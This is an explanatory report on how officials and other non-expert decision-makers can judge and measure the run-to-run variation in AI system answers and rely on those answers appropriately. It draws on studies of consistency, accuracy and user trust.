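# Teaching non-expert decision-makers to rely appropriately on AI systems whose answers vary

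## What appropriate reliance means when answers vary

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means accepting its answer only when that is the better choice, given what the person deciding could know. Researchers studied this problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, complicate the problem because they can answer the same question differently each time. Officials, analysts, clinicians and operators now use these models at work, and most have never learned how the models produce answers.

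Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether a claimant who left a job qualifies for unemployment benefit. The officer asks an AI system, which reads the file and answers "yes" with a paragraph of sensible reasons. The officer then asks the same question about the same file four more times. Three of these runs (a run is one answer to a given question) also give "yes", and one gives "no" with reasons that seem just as sensible. The case is invented but realistic. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports that AI is already part of benefits administration, where eligibility can depend on a question as simple as why the claimant left.

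### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this process in detail. If "yes" has a probability of 80% and "no" has 20% when the model gives its verdict, the answer will be "no" in one run out of five on average. An answer that depends partly on these random draws is called a stochastic output.

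A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the 80–20 split stays as it is. At T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 94–6, and at T = 2 roughly 67–33. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token.

A real verdict rarely depends on a single sampled answer. Each token a model generates constrains the tokens after it, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that this path dependence is why a model can answer the same question inconsistently in the same context. One run on the officer's file might start with the claimant's resignation and move towards disqualification, while another might start with a complaint about unpaid wages and conclude that the claimant had good cause for leaving.

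Answers can still vary somewhat at temperature zero, although in theory they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which one openly available model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of them 78 times. The variation arises because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers, and that order affects the rounding because computers keep a limited number of digits. (With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250.) When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. After the lab rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer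 mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a separate test the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to *GYROval* (2026), companies that sell access to models over the internet currently do not guarantee identical answers.

The variation that remains at temperature zero is much smaller than ordinary sampling variation. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes it as confined to the few items where the model is almost evenly split between two options. A stability check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) fits that description. The researchers ran Jev, a model that returns a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion, five times on the same chemistry answers. With one way of asking the question, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once, and every change was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. This is awkward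 for an office because officers most want advice on borderline claims.

Many users can no longer choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode, which GPT-6 Astra always uses. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and its future models will return an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed temperature altogether from the October 2026 version of its developer interface. An agency that planned to get rid of the variation by asking its supplier for "temperature zero" may no longer have that option.

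Making the system perfectly repeatable would have been a poor remedy in any case. If the model's probabilities are split 80–20 between "yes" and "no", at temperature zero it answers "yes" five times out of five, and the officer never learns about the split.

### Harmless variation and variation that changes the decision

Most differences between runs do not matter. In the Feynman experiment, the texts were identical for their first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. Similarly, it does not matter if the benefits officer gets "the claimant qualifies" from one run and "yes, this person is eligible" from another.

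*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes an example of the other kind of variation. The researchers gave GPT-4 a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa, who are unrelated, both have brothers. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Olive has only a sister. The correct answer is therefore Clarissa. Of the ten responses the researchers displayed, two named her from the start and eight began by naming Keira, though a few of those eight later contradicted themselves and ended with Clarissa or with nobody. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and a current model should solve this puzzle, but the example is useful because the responses disagree on the answer itself and the more common answer is wrong.

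Two runs can reach the same decision for different reasons, and this kind of variation is easy to overlook. For example, both may advise refusing a claim, one because the claimant resigned and the other because of a missed deadline. The difference matters because a refusal letter has to give grounds, and the claimant will appeal against those grounds.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI system judged which of two models had given the better answer to each of many prompts. An identical rerun changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The two models were closely matched, which made close calls common, and the researchers expect less instability where one model is plainly better. In a smaller spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a model named Luna gave the same result in 71 of 82 repeated gradings.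 These percentages come from grading tasks and do not carry over to benefit claims. The gap between the steady average and the unsteady individual verdicts is more likely to carry over, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in any average. An agency can therefore buy a system for its stable accuracy figure and still give some claimants answers that would have been different on another run.

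A stable answer is not necessarily correct. In a test on legal documents reported in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same label in all twelve responses on 25 of 30 items, but four of those 25 labels were wrong. Repeating a question does not reveal systematic errors like these.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when managers and designers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in it. Later discussions tend to omit abuse, but it matters because an officer who relies badly on an AI system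 may be working with a screen and a quota that somebody else chose.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See added the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, on which most later research depends. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, which with an AI system means accepting, changing, checking or rejecting its answer. Factors other than trust also affect reliance. An officer who distrusts the system may accept its answer because forty files are waiting, and one who trusts it may ignore it because opening the tool takes longer than reading the file. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish how people rely on a system.

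People can rely on an automated system too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In the benefits office, an officer over-relies by accepting a wrong answer, such as the stray "no" when the claimant qualifies, and under-relies by rejecting a right one, perhaps after seeing the system give conflicting answers on another file last week.

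Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It helps explain over-reliance but is not the same thing. An officer shows automation bias by approving a claim because the system answered "yes", even though an employer's letter in the file contradicts that answer. If the file contains no contradictory evidence, the officer may weigh everything properly and still accept a wrong answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as a usually unintended action and automation bias as one of several mechanisms behind it.

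Two further terms from Lee and See suit varying answers well. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. An officer who knows that the system is right about 80% of the time, and who gives every answer 80% trust, is well calibrated on average but has poor resolution. The officer trusts the answer on a borderline claim as much as the answer on a plain one, where every run would agree.

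Non-expert decision-makers here are people who are responsible for a decision but have no technical training in AI. They may be experts in their own field, such as physicians or judges. That expertise often helps them tell when an answer is wrong, but it does not include knowledge of the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. Any lawyer can look up a case, but legal education does not teach that software might invent one or give different advice when asked again.

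### Judging a decision that rests on one run

According to *Learning When Not to Decide*, the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s encoded statutes as fixed decision trees. Despite their many faults, these systems always gave the same result for the same facts, so an officer who had checked the result for one claim had checked it for every identical claim. Much of the trust people place in machines rests on this sort of experience, and Lee and See count reliability and predictability among the main foundations of trust. When output is stochastic, one good answer shows that the system can answer that question well, but not that it will do so again. Experience can still teach people how often the system answers well, but this takes many cases and some record of how they turned out.

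The usual chat window makes this harder because it shows only one answer. Swoopes and colleagues argue that users who see a single definitive-looking response may assume that the system is highly certain and has one correct answer. A "yes" looks the same whether the system gives that answer 80 or 99 times out of 100. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, their review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, that variation also makes answers harder to check. A supervisor who repeats the officer's question may get the opposite answer even though neither of them made a mistake.

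Varying answers also make it harder to say what good reliance is. Suppose two officers have copies of the same file. Each asks the system once, reads its reasons with equal care and accepts its answer, but one gets "yes" and the other "no". If the claimant qualifies, then by results alone the first officer relied appropriately and the second over-relied, although they behaved identically on equally good grounds. Passi and colleagues address this with a distinction from Fok and Weld (2023). Under an outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Under a strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the person accepts the answer when the system could be expected to do better than they would alone. The definition at the head of this section is strategy-graded because it includes a clause about what the person could know.

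That standard is fairer to the two officers, but it does not automatically excuse them. A person could know what a second run would have shown, since running the system again takes seconds. Whether an officer should have asked again depends on the stakes and on how often the system changes its answers on claims of that type. An officer can hardly be expected to find out alone how often that happens.

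Human advisers vary as well. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal judgement, people disagreed with one another far more than AI models did. The study compared different models with different people, so it does not show how much one model's answers would vary between runs. Still, it is a reason not to expect perfect consistency from software, since no benefits office achieves it either. Officers know that their colleagues disagree, but they may not know that the software's answers also vary.

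A weather forecast shows how advice can convey uncertainty. An 80% chance of rain tells listeners how much doubt there is, so they can decide whether to carry an umbrella. Anyone can also check such forecasts later, since about four in five of the days given that figure should have been wet. A single "yes" from the AI system does not show how uncertain the answer is. Asking five times reveals some of the uncertainty, but four "yes" answers out of five roughly indicate how often the system answers "yes" on this file, not an 80% chance that the claimant qualifies. If the file does not record why the claimant left the job, the answers may differ only because the system filled that gap differently each time. In that case, the right response is to call the former employer before deciding. *Learning When Not to Decide* includes test cases of this type, in which a competent adjudicator would wait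 for more facts.

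## Measuring how much the answers vary and what that reveals

An agency can measure how often its AI system changes its answers by giving it the same past cases several times. The test takes only simple arithmetic and no access to the software's internals. To check accuracy as well, the agency needs cases whose right answers it already knows, because repetition alone measures only consistency.

### The test step by step

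The agency starts by drawing perhaps a hundred closed files at random from its ordinary cases, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to pick memorable ones, and removes the outcome from each. If borderline claims are rare, the agency can add extra ones and report them separately. The outcome treated as correct should be the best available judgement, such as the decision after appeal, since the first decision may have been wrong. A model may have seen published decisions in training, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) changed the names of people and companies in the published American court decisions they used to build the test in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*.

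The wording of the question, the documents, the settings and the exact version of the model then have to stay the same, so that only chance can change the answers. Each run should begin in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence it. Testers easily forget to record the version. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by graduate students, but nobody had logged the model versions, so Ding had to repeat part of the experiment.

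After running each case several times, the tester groups the answers by the decision they imply, ignoring differences in wording. When the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test produced long legal analyses, the researchers asked in a follow-up question which party should win. The agreement rate for a case is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 out of 20 runs favour the claimant, the agreement rate is 70%.

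The agreement rate cannot fall below 50% on a yes/no question, but it can fall much lower when there are more options, so rates from different kinds of question are not comparable. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare on five-point and seven-point scales, ten times under each condition. The median agreement rate ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question. A rate of 63% would be poor for a yes/no verdict, but on a seven-point scale it is far higher than random answering would produce.

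The last step is to plot accuracy against agreement. The tester groups the cases by agreement, for example 50–69%, 70–89% and 90–100%, and works out how often the most common answer was right in each group. If accuracy rises steeply with agreement, officers can treat disagreement between runs as a reason to check the file more carefully. If accuracy barely changes, they will learn little from asking again.

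### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an agency tests a yes/no system on 100 cases. The system is right in 95% of runs on 80 of the cases, 50% of runs on another 10, and 5% of runs on the remaining 10. One run on each case gives 76 + 5 + 0.5 = 81.5 right answers on average, so the supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 81.5%.

Now the agency runs each case three times. If 95% of runs on a case are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The same calculation for the other cases gives the averages below.

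| Share of runs that are right | Cases | Three runs agree and are right | Three runs agree and are wrong | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| All cases | 100 | 69.8 | 9.8 | 20.3 |

The three runs agree on about 80 cases, and those answers are right about 88% of the time, up from 81.5%. But 8.6 of the 9.8 remaining errors are systematic. They come from the ten cases that the system nearly always gets wrong, so more runs will not expose them. If the agency requires ten runs to agree, accuracy rises only to 89%, while the number of cases that pass drops to 54. Even a case that the system gets right in 95% of runs will produce at least one stray answer in ten runs about 40% of the time.

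Disagreement is also an imperfect warning. The three runs disagree on 20 cases, and the system usually gets more than half of those cases right. Taking the majority answer on every case raises overall accuracy to 84.5%, and extra runs could not raise it above 85%.

A real agency does not know in advance which cases belong in which row, but it can use the known outcomes to find cases where the model's answers largely agreed but were wrong. Staff should read these cases together because they may share a cause, such as a filing deadline that changed after the model was trained.

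### Answers in free text

Many systems give a paragraph of advice instead of a verdict, so the tester has to decide which paragraphs count as the same answer. Self-consistency, introduced by Wang and colleagues, avoids most of this difficulty by comparing only the conclusions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the method as sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer. The premise is that a complex problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to many different answers. Researchers have since used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. This is reasonable only when errors do vary in that way, which they do not in the ten systematic cases above.

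Semantic entropy is a measure for answers that have no fixed options. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the calculation in three steps: sample several answers, cluster them by meaning, and compute how widely they spread over the clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the tester takes the share of runs in each cluster, *p*, multiplies it by its own logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

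H = −Σ p log p

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 if every run falls into one cluster, 0.72 if the runs split 80–20 between two clusters, and 1 if they split evenly between two.

The result depends heavily on which answers the tester counts as having the same meaning. In ten runs on the benefits claim, six might advise refusal because the claimant resigned, three might advise refusal because of a missed deadline, and one might advise approval. The agreement rate is 90% and the entropy is 0.47 if the tester groups these runs by decision alone, but 60% and 1.30 if the tester groups them by decision and reason. An agency that must state its grounds in the refusal letter should group by decision and reason.

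For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they had no shared idea of what counts as a unit of variation in text. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher could not say whether the stories were similar.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had the same difficulty in a higher-stakes setting in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five then-current models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked for a short paragraph of advice to the American president. Clustering by mutual implication failed because an answer of several sentences nearly always contains some detail that the others lack,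 so almost every answer formed its own cluster.

The researchers used BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using numerical representations of each word in its context. They defined inconsistency as one minus this score, so identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones get about 1. To interpret the values in between, they altered a set of ordinary answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave a mean inconsistency of 0.08, reordering the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They took an inconsistency of 0.25 or more to indicate that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning.

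Each simulation consisted of 20 runs at temperature 1, and the inconsistency score was the average over all 190 pairs of answers. Over 20 simulations per model, all five models scored well above what differences in wording would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Two GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73 both proposed talks through the United Nations. One also withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and held back further troops, while the other spent $200 million on automated defences and authorised crews to use flares and sound cannons.

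These scores are a rough guide to whether the advice itself differed. Two GPT-3.5 Turbo answers scored 0.39 as a pair, more than the average for texts whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed, yet both advised de-escalation through direct contact and protection for naval personnel. How the models compared on consistency also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers asked for a ranking of 19 fixed options, GPT-4 became one of the most consistent models. The crisis has no known right answer, so the experiment could not connect consistency with accuracy. An office that tests free-text advice will get more usable results if it first lists the differences that would change what somebody does, such as whether the ship withdraws, and then counts those.

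### Repeated legal and medical questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew 500 legal questions from federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. They asked each model each question 20 times, at temperature zero, to decide which party should win. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

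All three models agreed with the court only about half the time, which is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges. Claude 3.5's results show that stability can be a poor sign of agreement with the court on such questions. It gave the same answer in all 20 runs on nearly nine in ten questions, but only 53% of its answers matched the court's decision. Even if all its unstable answers were wrong, its unanimous answers matched the court at most 59% of the time.

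Those models date from 2024, and newer ones vary much less on questions with clear answers. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports running each model three times on 1,273 questions. Depending on the model, all three answers matched on 92.3% to 100% of the questions. Luna Decisions, one of the models at 100%, was 89.08% accurate in every run, so it gave the same wrong answer all three times on about 140 questions.

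The agreement rate has another limit when clinical choices involve competing values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models decided each case ten times at temperature 1. For 11 of them the median entropy was zero, meaning that each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. A panel of physicians disagreed strongly on the same cases, with a median entropy of 0.855 out of a possible 1. There was no evidence that the models varied more on the cases that divided the physicians. A clinician who gets the same recommendation ten times therefore cannot infer that colleagues would agree with it.

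The circumstances described in a case can also affect the spread. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares long and short consultations for two patients. With the short consultation, the median standard deviation of the models' ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for one patient and from 0.42 to 0.53 for the other. The physicians' ratings varied more than the models' throughout, and also spread further under time pressure. An agency should therefore include the constraints its staff work under in its test, not only tidy cases with unlimited time.

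### How well agreement predicts accuracy

Ding's students supplied large-scale data for the plot of accuracy against agreement. They ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but the rank correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

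On GPQA, the link between consistency and accuracy was weakest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model. Its agreement rate was at least 80% in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 36% of its highly consistent answers to the same questions. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and an agency should expect a current model to be wrong less often. But it should also expect the error rate among highly consistent answers to differ between models, as it did here within a single family.

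Better models do not necessarily make fewer systematic errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the wrong answers that a model gave in all 15 samples and at temperature zero. The nine models they tested had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but made repeated errors about as often as the smaller models or slightly more often.

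Semantic entropy worked well on the varying errors but failed on the repeated ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 88% of the time when the error varied, but only 46% when the error was repeated, compared with 50% for guessing.

If this pattern holds for newer systems, asking again will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a result consistent with that. Eight reasoning models answered questions from the American law school admission test five times each, and taking the most common answer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

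A different model may catch some errors that repetition misses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. In an exploratory check by Ding, however, smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. The question format may explain part of the difference, because Ding's four-option questions left less room for errors to differ than the open questions Tan and colleagues used. Agreement between two suppliers' models is better evidence than agreement between two runs of one model, but the agency still has to check it against known outcomes.

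### Agents that take many steps

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, filling in a form and sending a letter. Small variations can accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of going the usual way, only about two-thirds of runs go the usual way from start to finish.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times, across general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. The researchers scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give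 a score of only 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models and improved little over the two years, even though accuracy rose substantially. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often performed them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

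Tests on more recent models found similar variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five agents five times on 50 professional tasks. Depending on the model, the result changed between pass, partial and fail across runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks. On a second set of 66 tasks, done through a computer's command line, the range was 27% to 42%. The models tested on this second set included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

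For an agent that will do the same job every day, the chance that several runs in a row succeed is more useful than the average success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, 19.3% of single runs passed, but the agent passed all five runs on only 12 tasks (13.8%). It passed another 12 tasks in some runs but not all.

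An agent may succeed in two runs but do different things in each. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compares the medical orders that clinical agents place in runs with identical setups, including what the orders contain and where they are sent. Earlier medical studies of repeated runs had looked at single answers, such as an exam response or a triage level. An office that tests an agent should likewise save and compare the letters the agent sent, the records it changed and the payments it made.

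### How many runs are enough

Five runs per task is common in research on agents, and the people Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten outputs. These are small numbers for a single case. If the less common answer appears in 20% of runs, a tester will miss it about a third of the time with five runs and about a tenth of the time with ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs.

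Using only a few runs also makes agreement look higher than it is. If a system is in effect tossing a coin on a yes/no question, its average agreement rate will be 75% with three runs, 69% with five, 62% with ten and 59% with twenty, although the true figure is 50%. An agency that used three runs last year and ten this year could see agreement fall solely because it used more runs.

For estimating average performance, extra cases usually help more than extra runs. In the 87 tasks that Sediqin and colleagues gave to Sonnet, the variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. At those values, running 100 cases five times each would give an average score with a standard error of about 0.039. Running 500 different cases once each would halve that to about 0.019. However, one run per case can't show how often answers to the same case agree. A sensible compromise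 is to run every case five times, then run another 15 on the cases where the answers differed and on a random sample of those where they agreed.

Even then, the results are still estimates. Sonnet changed band on 25.3% of the 87 tasks, but on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in a separate round of five runs. The researchers had balanced the subset by difficulty and recorded result, which may explain some of the gap. They caution that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample.

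### Rewording the question and changing the model

Two officers seldom word a question the same way, so testing one fixed prompt understates how much the answers will vary in an office. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the effect of wording by setting the temperature to zero and writing 20 versions of their crisis briefing with the same meaning. For most of the models they tested this way, rewording produced about as much inconsistency as sampling a single briefing at temperature 0.2. When they changed the crisis, the adviser's role or the country receiving the advice, inconsistency generally rose to the level seen at temperature 0.6 or 0.8. They assumed that the right decision stayed the same across those larger changes, which is debatable.

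Later findings depend on the task. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites clinical research in which phrasing accounted for 8% to 50% variation in performance and the order of the information for 5% to 18%. But Ku found that GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on more than a thousand law school admission questions under three very different prompts. Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased instructions to agents and still found large differences between models, with modest improvement in the newest ones. A request to an agent leaves more to interpret than an admission test question, which contains everything needed to answer it.

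An office can write four versions of its question and run each five times to measure how much the answers vary with phrasing and how much they vary when the same question is repeated. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, they depend on phrasing, and a standard template for officers should help. If answers to the same version differ, a template will not remove the problem. The versions should include leading questions that officers really ask, such as "Is there any reason to refuse this claim?"

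Systematic errors can also persist when a prompt is reworded. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions.

These measurements apply only to the model version tested. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on the command-line tasks but more on the professional tasks, so an agency cannot assume that an upgrade will make the answers it gets steadier. It should keep its test cases private and repeat the whole test before it starts using a new version. It should also repeat the test when its standard prompt or the law changes. A change in the law may also alter the known outcomes.

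Agencies should compare versions of an AI system case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts the tasks that an agent stopped solving consistently and those that it started solving consistently. If ten of an agency's hundred cases go from reliably right to reliably wrong while ten others do the reverse, average accuracy stays the same. But officers who had learned from experience where they could rely on the old version would be mistaken about the new one in twenty cases.

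## Finding out what decision-makers base their trust on

An agency that has measured how much its system's answers vary still does not know how its staff decide which answers to accept. An officer who reads a single "yes" cannot see its agreement rate and has to judge it by what is on the screen, such as the reasons, the links and the tone. If officers trust long answers more than short ones, a lecture on how language models work may not change that habit, so it is worth finding out which cues they use before designing any training.

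### Think-aloud sessions, observation and short tests

In a think-aloud session, a person says what they are thinking as they work through a task. An agency can give officers a few closed cases with known outcomes, including at least one that the system gets wrong, and note what each officer looks at before accepting or rejecting the answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran such sessions with 16 people, chosen to vary in how much they knew about language models and how often they used them. Each person spent about an hour on a video call using ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7.

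When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ultimately agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they agreed in 9 of 13, and with slightly higher average confidence (6.15 against 5.97). There are too few cases to generalise from, but the participants' remarks were useful. Participants judged answers by the explanation, by whether ChatGPT contradicted itself and by the sources it gave. Many of them, particularly those who knew little about language models, also believed the explanation described how ChatGPT had reached its answer, which no user can verify. An agency can ask its own officers whether they believe this.

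The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. One reason they gave for being more confident was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Such repetition is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model also repeats its systematic errors.

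People may also behave differently when a researcher is listening. Participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time in the think-aloud sessions but only 25.8% of the time in the online experiment that followed. An agency should therefore also study ordinary work, using system logs that can show whether an officer opened a source, asked again or edited the answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recommend this kind of evidence over reports of satisfaction or confidence. They distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because an officer may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Logs can show whether an officer checked an answer but not whether they doubted it, so the think-aloud sessions are still needed.

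The last step is a short test of each suspected cue. The agency prepares two versions of the same answer, for example with and without an explanation, and assigns them to officers at random. No officer sees the same case twice, and half of the answers are wrong. With forty officers and eight cases each, this gives 80 judgements of wrong answers with the cue and 80 without. If officers accept about three-quarters of the wrong answers, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more could be clearly distinguished from chance. A small office should test only one or two cues that came up often in the think-aloud sessions.

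### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues followed their sessions with an experiment on 308 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer unaided. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they came with an explanation and whether they came with links to three sources, and each person saw all eight combinations once. Participants never learned whether an answer was right.

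| What Theta's answer included | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation to an answer made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When answers came with neither, people agreed more with the wrong ones than the right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to guess wrong.

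The explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when an explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An agency that asks its officers whether the system explains its answers well would therefore learn almost nothing about whether they can spot its mistakes.

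The best display depends on how accurate the system is. If people kept agreeing at the rates in the table, showing sources alone would produce the highest share of correct decisions with a system that is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing sources with an explanation would do better. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would make 74% of decisions correctly with sources and an explanation, 69% with sources alone, and 90% if they accepted every answer. These projections are rough, since people might behave differently with a better system, but they show that an agency can lose more from officers rejecting right answers than accepting wrong ones.

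Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a source, and 45 did so on all four occasions when they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Some participants also wrote that simply seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment led to real and relevant pages, but invented or irrelevant links could do harm if officers count them without opening them.

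### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally when a language model wrote the explanations and were not randomly assigned, so participants may have done better on those three questions for some other reason.

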